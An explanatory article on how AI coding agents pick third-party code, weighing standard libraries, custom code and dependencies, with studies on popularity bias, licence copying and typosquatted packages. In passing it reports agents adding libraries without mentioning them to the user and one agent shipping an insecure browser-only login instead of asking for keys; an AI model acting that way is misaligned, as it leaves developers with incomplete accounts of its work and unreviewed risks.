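# How AI agents should choose third-party code

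## What an agent decides when it uses other people's code

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, writing code and executing commands until it has finished a programming task. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, instructions and permissions. It can also run hooks, which are fixed checks that block an action before it takes effect or test it afterwards. Nearly all software reuses third-party code, which is code written by people outside the project, and an agent has to choose it much as a human programmer would. Engineers used to make this choice by weighing cost, licence, security and upkeep. Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that agents now add outside libraries without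 explicit instruction and may not mention them in their reply to the user.

### One small task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a small Python program read dates from text files. The `datetime` module in Python's standard library can already turn a string such as "2011-11-04" into a date. The agent could also install a package, which is an archive of reusable code published under a name. Python packages come from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use a similar one called npm. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes PyPI as open to all Python developers to distribute and download code, so a package's presence there doesn't show that anyone has vetted it.

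One obvious candidate is python-dateutil, a library from 2003 that parses dates in almost any format. To adopt it, the agent adds the name to the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages a project needs and the versions it allows. In Python the manifest is usually `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`, and the entry `python-dateutil>=2.9` allows version 2.9 or later. The library is now a dependency of the project. It requires a package named six, so the installer also fetches six, a transitive dependency that the manifest doesn't list. Many projects also keep a lock file, in which the package manager records the exact version of every package it installed, including six.

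The library installed as `python-dateutil` is imported in code as `dateutil`, and attackers have exploited this kind of mismatch. *Developers are advised to purge these malicious packages* (Jangid, 2019) reported that Python's security team had removed a fake named "python3-dateutil" from PyPI, along with a second package, for stealing cryptographic keys. In *malicious packages found to be typo squatting in pypi*, Snyk, which sells tools that scan for malicious packages, traced the theft to the second package, which the fake pulled in as a dependency. A programmer who inspected only python3-dateutil would have missed the malicious code.

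An agent can also add third-party code without using a registry, for example by pasting in twenty lines of date-handling code that it remembers or finds on a forum. The manifest won't list this snippet, so tools that check the manifest for known flaws will miss it. Projects copy whole libraries in the same way, as with the copy of python-dateutil in the Firefox browser's source tree.

Agents have added two kinds of third-party code, MCP servers and agent skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. One might let the model search PyPI, for example. An agent skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a type of task. A skill for cleaning up spreadsheets might tell the agent to install a date library. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million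 public skills, nine times the number available three months before. Of these, 15.48% depend on software packages and 22.25% on external services, but skills have no standard place to declare either. Skills also reuse other skills, and 73.33% of the PyPI packages in the resulting dependency graphs came in this way, so someone who read only the first skill would not see them. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (2026) describes a tool that some developers use to give skills and MCP servers a manifest and a lock file, as older package managers do for software packages.

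### How an option reaches the agent

The agent in the example may never compare these possibilities, because it can only weigh the ones that come to its attention. The fastest way to find a package is to recall one, and the model has seen dateutil in so much training text that it writes the name from memory. But memory goes out of date. Python's documentation used to warn that the built-in parser was limited and recommend dateutil for full ISO 8601 dates (the international format, year first). The Python-checkins message *Expand fromisoformat to include most of ISO-8601* records that in 2022 the developers made the parser accept more formats and deleted that advice. A model that learned mainly from older text could still add a package for a job that Python now does by itself.

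An agent can also follow existing code, using python-dateutil, for example, if the manifest already lists it or other files import it. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong quotes a published system prompt from Claude Code that tells the model to use the project's existing libraries and not to assume that a well-known one is available. An empty project has no existing libraries to use, and Ong argues that the model's training then determines the choice.

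An agent can correct what it recalls by reading documentation or searching. For example, the documentation of pyiso8601, a small date parser, refers readers who want more to arrow, pendulum and python-dateutil, and also to Python's built-in function. Some models look things up more often than others. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) observed two late-2026 models writing manifests for Java projects. Claude Opus 5.5 queried the Java registry first in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30.

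Finally, the harness may present options to the model through connected MCP servers, installed skills, or a project file such as `AGENTS.md` that names preferred libraries. The machine the agent runs on also has some influence. Ong describes a Codex cloud sandbox with a fixed set of preinstalled tools and no network access during execution. A package already installed there has an obvious advantage, though he has not measured how large the advantage is.

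### The order of decisions

Before installing a package, an agent has to settle six matters: need, candidates, identity and source, trust, version, and permission. Settling them in that order saves work because an early answer can make the rest unnecessary.

Whether the agent needs a package depends on what the text files contain. According to the Python documentation, the built-in parser has accepted most valid ISO 8601 strings since Python 3.11, with a few exceptions, such as dates that give only a year and month. The version requirement matters less than it used to. In October, Willison (2026) linked to a post marking the arrival of Python 3.15 and the retirement of 3.10, the last version with the narrower parser. So if every line looks like "2011-11-04T00:05:23Z", the agent doesn't need a package. If the files contain strings like "Sat Oct 11 17:13:46 UTC 2003", which python-dateutil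 parses in the opening example of its documentation, the agent has a good reason to use outside code.

The agent then gathers candidates, compares them with the task, and chooses one. Before judging whether to trust the package, it has to confirm that the name it will type belongs to the project it means to use. The two decades of maintenance behind python-dateutil, for example, are no reason to trust python3-dateutil, which is a different package. To judge trust, the agent checks who maintains the package, what its licence is, and what else gets installed with it (python-dateutil brings in a package called six). It then picks a release that runs on the project's version of Python and has no published security flaw. If no release passes, the agent goes back to the candidates.

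It is harder to say when the agent should consider permission. It should apply a standing rule against new dependencies from the start. But a request for approval is of little use to the developer until the agent can name the package, the version and the reason, and the agent has to ask before installation, because installing the package puts a stranger's code on the machine.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) propose a test task close to the running example. A repository's tests for ISO 8601 parsing are failing, dateutil is available, and the rules forbid new dependencies. An agent passes if it calls dateutil's parser and fails if it adds another package or writes its own parser. They also plan paired tasks that differ only in whether the useful dependency is present, because the same patch can be right in one project and wrong in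 another.

### How often agents face these decisions

Two studies that draw on the same collection of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge, give figures that seem to contradict each other. The collection, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains pull requests that five agents (Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025, so the figures describe agents more than a year old. Both studies use the 33,596 pull requests that have full details, which come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

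Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that 345 of 26,760 pull requests, or 1.3%, added a new dependency. The decision looks rare by this measure, but Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes across 33,596 pull requests, an average of about 1.6 per pull request.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Twist and Zhang's 1.3% is a share of pull requests, and each pull request counts once however many packages it adds. Their 345 pull requests contain 2,128 additions, an average of about six each, because a few set up entire new projects. Singla and colleagues counted every change to a manifest, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% were removals and 25.5% were version updates. They also covered seven package ecosystems, while Twist and Zhang covered four languages.

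These differences do not fully explain the gap. Forty-five per cent of 53,277 is about 24,000 additions, eleven times what Twist and Zhang found. The 6,836 pull requests they left out would need more than three additions each to account for the rest, when those they examined averaged 0.08. A few enormous pull requests could make up the difference, but the way the programs read the files may matter too. Twist and Zhang extracted only the lines that a change adds. In a Python requirements file, such a line is recognisable as a dependency by itself. In JavaScript's `package.json`, the line `"lodash": "~4.17.21"` is a dependency only because of the block around it, and the line that opens the block is often unchanged and so not extracted. Twist and Zhang report new dependencies in just 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, although 2,847 of them imported an external library. An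 undercount would be consistent with these figures, but it remains a guess, because Twist and Zhang tested their parsers and checked 100 changes per language by hand.

The larger figure may instead be too high. AIDev stores changes by commit (one saved step of the work), so a program that simply adds them up will count a package twice if the agent adds it, removes it and adds it back. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) notes that the dataset may also cut off the ends of very large changes, which would lower both counts.

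The 1.3% is best read as a low estimate of how often an agent brought a new package into an established project. The 53,277 is a count of edits, so we can't tell from it what share of pull requests included one. People edited manifests far more per pull request, making 63,785 changes in 6,618 pull requests in the same data, or nearly ten each, though Singla and colleagues caution that humans and agents may have been doing different work. Neither total includes decisions that leave the manifest unchanged, such as reusing a package, pasting a snippet or calling an MCP server. Using a library is also much more common than adding one. Twist and Zhang found new import statements, for built-in or external libraries, in 29.5% of pull requests.

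Agents behave differently in new projects. Sharma and colleagues ran each of 60 short requests three times with both of their agents, without naming any package. Opus 5.5 declared the expected package in 146 of 180 runs and DeepSeek in 139 of 180. The researchers had built each request around a heavily downloaded package, so these rates overstate how often everyday requests would lead an agent to declare one. The rates also varied widely by ecosystem. Opus declared the package in all 30 Java runs but in only 9 of 30 npm runs.

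### How an agent differs from a human chooser

A person who wants a date library will probably read a page or two about it and may wait a day before deciding. An agent can name a package, install it and build on it in the same session. Sharma and colleagues stress that this speed weakens existing safeguards. Bots that look for outdated dependencies check the shared repository on a schedule, and by the time one runs, the agent has already executed the code on the developer's machine.

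Agents often pause only briefly for human review, or not at all. Harnesses have approval controls that make the agent wait for a human before each action, but users can switch them off. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that one person oversees close to nine in ten agent pull requests. The median repository had only one or two of these in three months. The heavy use was in projects with five or fewer contributors, where a second reviewer is hardest to find.

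Agents also tend to make the same choices repeatedly. A programmer who habitually uses dateutil affects a few projects, but a model with the same habit, as Lulla and Zhang observe, carries it into many codebases at once. Ong reports that rewording a request to Claude Code left the chosen tool unchanged about 76% of the time; his company, Amplifying, sells such benchmarks to toolmakers, who have an interest in the results. Mistakes also recur. In each of the three repetitions by Sharma and colleagues, Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in exactly 14 runs, with the same split among ecosystems. Some of that agreement is unsurprising because the prompts were identical. The surrounding code seems to produce more variety in established projects, where Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 different external libraries.

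### What makes a choice good

It is better to judge an agent's choice by what could be known when it chose than by how the choice turned out. Judging by outcome would penalize an agent for picking a sound library in which someone found a flaw a year later, and reward one that typed a half-remembered name that happened to be right. Singla and colleagues judge security by what was known at the time, marking a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was public before the pull request went in.

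An agent can find out more than its model learned in training. A model trained before Python 3.11 lacks information about that version's wider date parser, but the agent can look up the current documentation. If it adds a package without looking, it has chosen badly even if the package works perfectly. How much checking to expect depends on the stakes and on the access the harness allows. The fake dateutil package illustrates what might be reasonable to expect. Its malicious dependency was on PyPI for nearly a year, and for most of that time an agent could hardly have found a public warning. However, the genuine project's documentation gave the correct install command throughout, so installing python3-dateutil would have been a bad choice even on the first day, before anyone knew that it led to stolen keys.

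## Whether to write the code or take it from someone else

An agent that needs a function can reuse something already in the project, call the language's standard library, write new code, copy a snippet, or add a dependency. Any of these can pass the same tests at first. They differ mainly in who has to find and fix the flaws later, which an agent trying to pass tests has little reason to consider.

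### What each option costs

Reusing what the project has usually takes the least work, because the team already maintains that code or has already accepted the package it comes from. But the agent has to search the repository for a helper function whose name it can't guess. The language's maintainers fix the functions in the standard library, and the project gets those fixes when it upgrades. But built-in functions often do less than those in packages, and a project on an old version of the language lacks the newer ones.

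When an agent writes new code, the project has to maintain it alone, and no outside users will find bugs first and report them. A copied snippet has the same problems, and it also keeps any security flaw that the original author later fixes. The snippet may also come with licence conditions that nobody on the project has read.

A dependency can deliver a fix to all its users in one release, but those users must trust everyone who can publish it or any package it needs. Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Small World with High Risks* that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. An attacker who took over one of those maintainers' accounts could get code onto the developer's machine.

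### Licences on copied and generated code

An open-source licence permits reuse on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 mostly require attribution and a note of any changes. Copyleft licences such as the GPL generally require anyone who distributes software that builds on the code to release it under the same licence, so many commercial products can't use that code. An agent that adds a dependency can look up the licence by the dependency's name, but snippets and code that a model reproduces from its training data often come without licence information.

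*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models reproduce existing code. To set a standard for telling copying from coincidence, the researchers first had WizardCoder, a model with public training data, complete 10,000 Python functions that it had trained on and 10,000 that it had not, given only their openings. They counted an output as copying only if the original function was longer than ten lines and had a cyclomatic complexity above 3 (roughly, several separate paths through the code). The output also had to score above 0.6 out of 1 for text similarity to the original and share at least one identical comment with it. Twenty-four outputs met the standard, all for functions in the training data. In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 more did, again all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers reviewed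 those 33 pairs, and on average each ruled out independent creation in 32.

The team then tested 14 models on 4,187 widely reused functions. GPT-4o produced 47 strikingly similar outputs (1.12%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 84 (2.01%). When asked for the licence of the matching code, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and Claude 69%. Across all the models, only 25 outputs matched copyleft code. Claude named the right licence for two of them, and the other models named none correctly.

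These rates don't transfer to an agent's everyday work. Each prompt contained the original file's own comments and imports, which makes copying more likely than a request in the user's words would. The standard also misses looser copies, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) tested ChatGPT on more than 70,000 generated methods and reports a similar order of magnitude, with possible copyleft violations in at most 3.35% of cases. Matches became more likely when the request included more context. Coding agents work with a lot of context, though most of it is the user's own code.

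The licence risk is probably small for short functions. WizardCoder sometimes wrote near-identical versions of simple functions that were not in its training data, because there are few ways to write them. A long function that includes someone else's comments is worth checking. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of generated code. Sessionize's *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance* announces a talk on doing this with the open-source scanner SCANOSS, using a reference collection 35 times the size of LiCoEval's.

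### What agents do when nobody names a tool

The most detailed figures on whether agents write code themselves or use someone else's come from Amplifying's *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects: a Next.js web application, a Python API, a React application that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. The requests covered 20 categories, each worded five ways. Some categories didn't suit every project, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each combination three times, giving 2,430 responses, and the researchers reset the project between requests. Another Claude Code agent read the responses and found a clear main pick in 2,073. In 57% of the rest, Claude Code had asked a question or requested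 permission before going ahead.

Custom code accounted for 252 picks, or 12%. Ong and Vikati call it the most common answer, but that total combines picks from 12 categories, while a product like GitHub Actions competes in only one. In the study's counts, custom code came first in three of the 20 categories (feature flags, authentication and, narrowly, real-time updates), although Ong later wrote that it was the top pick in 12.

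Feature flags are switches that let a team turn on part of a program for some users only. Claude Code wrote its own system in 55 of the 80 responses with a clear pick, or 69%. Another 55 responses had no clear pick, so it wrote its own in 41% of all 135 responses.

For authentication in the Python project, the custom share was 100%, but the label "custom" is misleading. Claude Code avoided an outside login service but still relied on two outside packages, passlib for passwords and python-jose for login tokens.

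In other categories, one product received almost all the picks. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases automatically, received 152 of 162, and the payment service Stripe received 64 of 70. Redux, long a standard library for managing data in React applications, received none of 88, although 23 responses mentioned it.

The study has several limits. Claude Code extracted the picks from its own responses, and when Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom picks by hand, only about 80% were really custom. If that rate held for all 252, the custom share would fall from 12% to about 10%. The projects were new, so they had little existing code to reuse, and they used only JavaScript, TypeScript or Python. Amplifying also has a commercial interest beyond selling benchmarks, because it advises toolmakers on what to improve (Amplifying, 2026).

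For *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (March 2026), Ong gave both agents 60 requests in 12 categories across five projects. He reviewed all 1,470 responses by hand, correcting 224 picks from an automated first pass, and found a clear pick in 1,452. For *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026), Ong and Vikati repeated the February requests with newer models.

| Study | Agent and model | Custom code, share of identifiable picks |
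|---|---|---|
| February, 20 categories | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| February, 20 categories | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 11.8% |
| February, 20 categories | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 13.7% |
| March, 12 categories | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 33% |
| March, 12 categories | Codex, GPT-5.3 | 28% |
| July, 20 categories | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 20.5% |
| July, 20 categories | Claude Code, Fable 5 | 21.4% |

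Opus 4.6 appears in the table at both 13.7% and 33%, and the difference comes more from the studies than from the model. The March categories left out payments and automated testing, where agents nearly always use someone else's code. They included role-based access control, the rules for which users may do what, where Claude Code wrote its own system in 81% of responses and Codex in 55%. Ong also counted any response in which the agent wrote working code as custom, whatever tools the text mentioned. Both studies included feature flags, and Claude Code wrote its own in 41% of all responses each time.

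The rise from February to July is better evidence of change, since the requests and projects stayed the same. Caching, which means storing recent results so that a program needn't recompute them, changed the most. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 16 of 28 picks. Ong and Vikati think newer models build more because they are more capable. But both newer models also learned from more recent data, and Anthropic may have changed the harness between the runs, so the cause is uncertain.

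Armature, a rival firm that also sells help in getting products picked, reported a lower figure for Codex. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature found that Claude Code built its own solution in 19% of applicable sessions, compared with roughly 10% for Codex and Cursor. The difference between the two firms' results suggests that an agent has no single build rate, because the rate depends so much on what people ask it to build.

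### Cheap code against maintained code

Programmers argued about whether to use very small packages long before agents could write the same code in seconds. The usual example is left-pad, an 11-line npm package that adds characters to the start of a string. Its disappearance from npm in March 2016 affected Facebook, Airbnb and Netflix, according to *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021). In surveys cited by the paper, 23.9% of JavaScript developers called trivial packages a bad practice, compared with 70.3% of Python developers.

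Developers who used trivial packages told researchers that they expected well-tested code, but *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports that only about 28% of trivial npm packages and 49% of trivial PyPI packages had tests. Installing a trivial package can also bring in many others, since 18.4% of those on npm and 2.9% of those on PyPI had more than 20 dependencies. *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (2017) gives the example of user-home, whose single line of working code calls a second package, os-homedir.

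A package's small size doesn't make it safer either. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) compared known vulnerabilities in 3,220 trivial and ordinary npm packages and found a negligible difference. A few trivial packages had more than 100 known vulnerabilities.

The case against such packages is stronger now that models can easily write small functions. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, argued in *Build It Yourself* (2025) that developers should write small functions themselves. He finds it quicker to have a model produce one than to work out which dependency to use. The argument is strongest where the function will never need to change. For example, the npm package negative-zero checks in four lines whether a number is negative zero. The definition of negative zero won't be revised, so a project that depends on the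 package gains almost nothing from future releases. Even popular packages can go without updates. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) describes is-number, which checks whether a value is a number. It had four contributors and no update in six years, yet a user asking for improvements put its downloads at 69 million a week.

Nolan Lawson, who wrote a small package called blob-util, accepted in *The Fate of "Small" Open Source* (2025) that models would replace libraries like his, but regretted losing the teaching that came with them. Pinggy raises a practical objection, that a team that builds its own version also takes on the maintenance, edge cases and security review. An agent makes the first draft easier to write, but doesn't make that other work easier. A widely used library has already been run on odd inputs that neither the agent nor its user would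 think to test.

Fable 5 handled this sensibly when asked to add caching to the Python project. It wrote a small cache that keeps results in the program's own memory. The stated reason was that this suits a program running as a single process, and that Redis, a separate data store, could replace it later. Redis was the named replacement in all 16 of the model's custom caches, and about a third of its custom builds overall included the name of a specific product. A team that follows this pattern can postpone a dependency until it needs one, provided somebody remembers the condition written in the code.

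Sometimes an agent writes its own code for reasons unrelated to quality. In the React project, Fable 5 wrote its own login because the service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". The login ran entirely in the browser, where users can alter the code, so it couldn't by itself protect data on a server. It may be good enough for a demonstration, but the agent should have asked for the keys before anyone relied on it. Models also make the opposite error, such as importing NumPy, a library for numerical work, for tasks that plain Python handles easily.

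Agents now write code so quickly that most of the work is confirming that the code is right. An agent can reasonably write a function itself if a reviewer can check it in a minute and its specification won't change. If correctness depends on rules that other people keep revising, or on handling inputs that an attacker chooses, third-party code is worth the extra trust it requires, as long as someone maintains it.

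### Three cases

Suppose a program has to pad "7" to "007". JavaScript has had a built-in method for this, `padStart`, since 2017, and Python has `rjust`. The agent should use those, or in a language without such a function, write the few lines itself and test them on an empty string and on one that is already long enough. A package is never worth installing for this, because the code won't need future fixes.

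**Parsing dates.** Python's built-in ISO parser handles the simplest dates. A format like "Sat Oct 11 17:13:46 UTC 2003" also needs no package if every line uses it, because the standard library's `strptime` can read it with a matching pattern. The result has no time zone attached, so the agent has to add UTC. If the files mix many formats, the agent should use python-dateutil or whatever date library the project already has. Writing a general parser is the worst choice, since it would have to cover time zones, month names and partial dates that the sample files may not contain.

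An agent that uses a library to parse dates still has to decide whether the day or the month comes first. The string "03/04/2025" means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain, and python-dateutil uses the American order unless the caller specifies otherwise. The agent has to find out where the files came from, or ask.

**Verifying a cryptographic signature.** When Stripe tells a shop's server that a customer has paid, it signs the message so that the server can reject forgeries. The agent should never write the cryptography for this check itself. A faulty verifier that accepts every message will pass any test that uses only genuine ones, and the shop may not discover the fault until someone sends a false payment message. If the project already uses Stripe's library, the agent should call that library's verification function. For signatures based on a shared secret, Python's standard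 library has the `hmac` module, which includes a comparison function designed not to leak information through its timing. Python has no built-in equivalent for public-key signatures, so those justify a dependency such as the `cryptography` package.

Maintained libraries have flaws too. Up to version 3.3.0, python-jose, the package Claude Code used for its "custom" logins, could confuse one type of key with another when checking a token (CVE-2024-33663). But the maintainers published a fix that every project could install, while a project that had made the same mistake in its own code would have had to find it alone. The agent still has to write the few lines that call the library, and it should test them by altering a signed message and checking that the server rejects it.

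## Finding candidates without defaulting to the most familiar library

The first library an agent names is usually a famous one. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, so it is most likely to produce the names that appeared most often in similar code during training. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how many Python files on GitHub imported particular libraries in early 2025. There were 13.8 million for NumPy, 5.3 million for pandas, which handles tables of data, and 42,800 for Polars, a newer library that does much the same job as pandas. Model developers rarely publish their training data, but if it resembles GitHub, pandas appears in it more than a hundred times as often as Polars.

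An agent may have good reasons to choose pandas over Polars. Popularity can be evidence of quality, since a library with millions of users has had many people looking for its bugs. The model may also write better pandas code than Polars code because it has seen more of it. But the agent may just take the first name that came up, even where the task favours Polars. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, warns that agents may do this without checking whether the familiar option suits the task. Choosing a well-known option more often than its fitness for the task warrants is usually called popularity bias.

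### What the 2025 experiments found

The main evidence that models choose from a narrow set of libraries comes from older models. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model gave three answers to each of 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solution. Each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all the tasks. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it.

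Both figures look worse than they are. The reference solutions use only 34 libraries, so the models drew on about as many as the tasks called for. The figure of 192 pools 24 answers to each task, three from each model. Individual models used NumPy in fewer of those tasks, from 76 (DeepSeek-LLM) to 165 (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The prompt also told the models to use at least one external library, which encourages them to use NumPy even for a task as simple as averaging a few numbers. But that instruction can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers dropped it for two of the models, the same few libraries remained the most common and appeared about as often.

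The team also asked each model 100 times for the initial code of five kinds of project. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer framework. Pandas appeared in 58% of the benchmark tasks and Polars in none. Twist and colleagues see these gaps as signs that the models prefer established libraries, because the newer ones were gaining GitHub stars faster. But stars measure attention, and people can buy them. The benchmark tasks were also small, so a model had little reason to prefer a library designed for speed.

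Comparing what models recommend with what they use gets closer to isolating popularity bias, because it measures each model against its own advice. The researchers asked each model to rank the best libraries for each project, then compared that ranking with how often the model used each library. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project had a statistically significant correlation, ranging from 0.41 to 0.73. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ranked FastAPI first for the web server but used Flask three times as often as it used FastAPI.

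The models' first choices matched the libraries they used most more often than those correlations suggest. In the database and web server projects, the library a model ranked first was also the one it used most in 15 of 16 cases. Neither project showed a significant correlation, probably because the models used too few libraries to produce a meaningful ranking. But for programming languages, a model's top recommendation was the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Seven of the eight models ranked C++ first for a fast trading platform, for example, but when all eight wrote one, seven used Python most.

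In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in coding style. They showed 13 models pairs of solutions to the same task, first described in words and then as code. The models often preferred one solution when reading the descriptions and the other when reading the code. A developer who asks a model which library it would use should therefore also check which one it installs.

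### Why agents in real projects look more varied

Agents seem to choose more widely in their pull requests, where Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 external libraries. The researchers contrast this variety with the narrow range in the earlier experiments, and suggest that it arises because agents see the whole project and have more autonomy.

Part of the contrast comes from how libraries are counted. A count of distinct libraries grows with the number of projects examined. The Python pull requests come from 530 repositories and import 948 external libraries, fewer than two per repository. Counts also depend on whether they include only third-party libraries. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) reports 46 distinct libraries for o1-preview on a set of Stack Overflow questions, but only about 26 of those were third-party.

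A few libraries can also account for much of the use in a sample that contains thousands. Among pull requests that imported any external library, 36% of those in TypeScript or JavaScript imported React, and 42% of those in Python imported the testing tool pytest. Amplifying's surveys of new projects found categories in which one product got nearly all the picks.

Existing project code probably explains much of the rest. Few of the pull requests added a dependency, so most imports used packages that a project already had. To test how strongly existing code steers a model, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, had three models write ten-file projects and gave them a first file that used a particular company's cloud service. The later files mostly used the same company, although their tasks didn't require it. New dependencies are better evidence of what agents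 choose for themselves. Those were varied too, with 1,119 distinct packages among 2,128 additions, but Twist and Zhang trace much of this variety to the few pull requests that set up whole new projects.

There is weaker evidence that autonomy widens an agent's choices. Catal and colleagues found that Google's services made up 79% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices when it worked as an agent, and 43% when it wrote the same ten files in one response without tools. GPT-5.4 Mini's preference for its own provider's services hardly changed. The experiment measured preference for a provider's services rather than for popular libraries, but it shows that tools and extra steps don't automatically widen an agent's choices.

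Newer models may also have different favourites. Lulla and Zhang point out that in Amplifying's data, a newer version of Claude switched entirely from one database library, Prisma, to another, Drizzle. There is no sign that it chose from a wider range of libraries. FastAPI is among the ten external libraries that agents imported most often in Python pull requests, and Flask isn't, though the projects' earlier decisions may explain that.

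None of these studies shows how often an agent passes over a better library for a more famous one. Lulla and Zhang plan an experiment that would help. They will tell Claude Code and Codex to reuse existing libraries without naming any, and record what share of the choices go to the most frequently chosen library. They don't treat an even spread as ideal, because the candidates are rarely equally suitable. For the same reason, a high share for one library won't prove bias unless someone also checks how well the alternatives fit.

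### When popularity should count

The case for choosing the famous library is based on the premises that popular libraries tend to be better and that agents make fewer mistakes with them.

Popularity is a reasonable but limited reason to choose a library. A widely used library has been run on more unusual inputs, and other tools are more likely to work with it. But popularity also reflects age and habit, so a package like is-number can stay popular without updates. Agents' choices now also add to download counts, so a high count may partly reflect which libraries earlier models chose.

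Popularity is better than no evidence when an agent knows nothing else about two libraries, but it adds much less once the agent has read their release histories and open bugs, which takes seconds. Popularity is also weak evidence that a library suits a particular task. Most people who are happy with pandas have data that fits in memory, so their experience doesn't help someone whose dataset is too large for that.

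The second premise has better evidence. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that models succeed more often with mainstream technologies. In a more recent test, *ADK Arena* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write small agents using each of 51 Python frameworks, with access to the framework's documentation and source code. The code passed the researchers' checks in 63% of attempts with the 26 most downloaded frameworks and 51% with the other 25. Passing meant only that the agent could run on a benchmark. The team also included researchers at Microsoft, which makes some of the frameworks.

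That advantage is modest, and results varied widely within each group. LlamaIndex, the sixth most downloaded framework, passed in only 2 of 8 attempts, but Agent Squad, from the less downloaded half, passed in 7 of 8.

A model can also make mistakes with a familiar library when the library changes quickly. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF using LangChain, the most downloaded framework in Huang and colleagues' list. Three of the program's import statements named the right components but failed because LangChain had moved them to other modules.

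An agent can partly make up for not knowing a library by reading its documentation. Chen and colleagues tested four small or mid-sized models from 2024 on four less common libraries, including Polars. Adding documentation to the prompt raised the models' success by 83% to 220%, and code examples helped most. These are best-case figures, because the researchers built the tasks from examples that were in the documentation. Majdoub and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-5, current documentation and checked their code automatically, which cut library errors by 38% to 55%. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) found that documentation mattered more than model size when a library's functions had changed.

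An agent may still use an unfamiliar library poorly after reading about it. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), models that received the exact documentation and source code for a private library still did worse than a model trained to use it. Huang and colleagues found that agents actually used the framework in 28% to 40% of runs, whatever reference material they had, and in 33% of runs when they had none. To find out which library it can use well for a particular task, the agent can write a small part of the task with each of the leading candidates and run the code.

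Popularity is therefore a sensible way to choose between two libraries that both meet the requirements, but it doesn't justify choosing one that fails a requirement. If every agent breaks ties this way, new libraries may struggle to find users. That is a real drawback, but it is hard to justify giving one user a riskier library to keep the ecosystem diverse. Agents can still consider newer libraries and choose them when they are better.

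### A procedure for listing candidates

An agent can do this in four steps.

1. **Write the requirements before any names.** They should describe the job and its limits, such as the size of the data or the version of Python. "Load the table into memory" is a poor requirement, because it describes one way of doing the job and rules out libraries that work differently.
2. **Search the registry by what the code has to do.** A search for "pandas alternative" finds libraries that resemble pandas, while a search for "process large CSV files" can also find other approaches.
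3. **Include at least one less familiar candidate.** It has to be able to do the job, since adding an obviously unsuitable library just to reject it proves nothing.
4. **State why the winner fits.** The reason should mention a requirement and explain where the runner-up fell short. "Popular and well supported" could describe any famous library, so it doesn't show that the agent compared anything.

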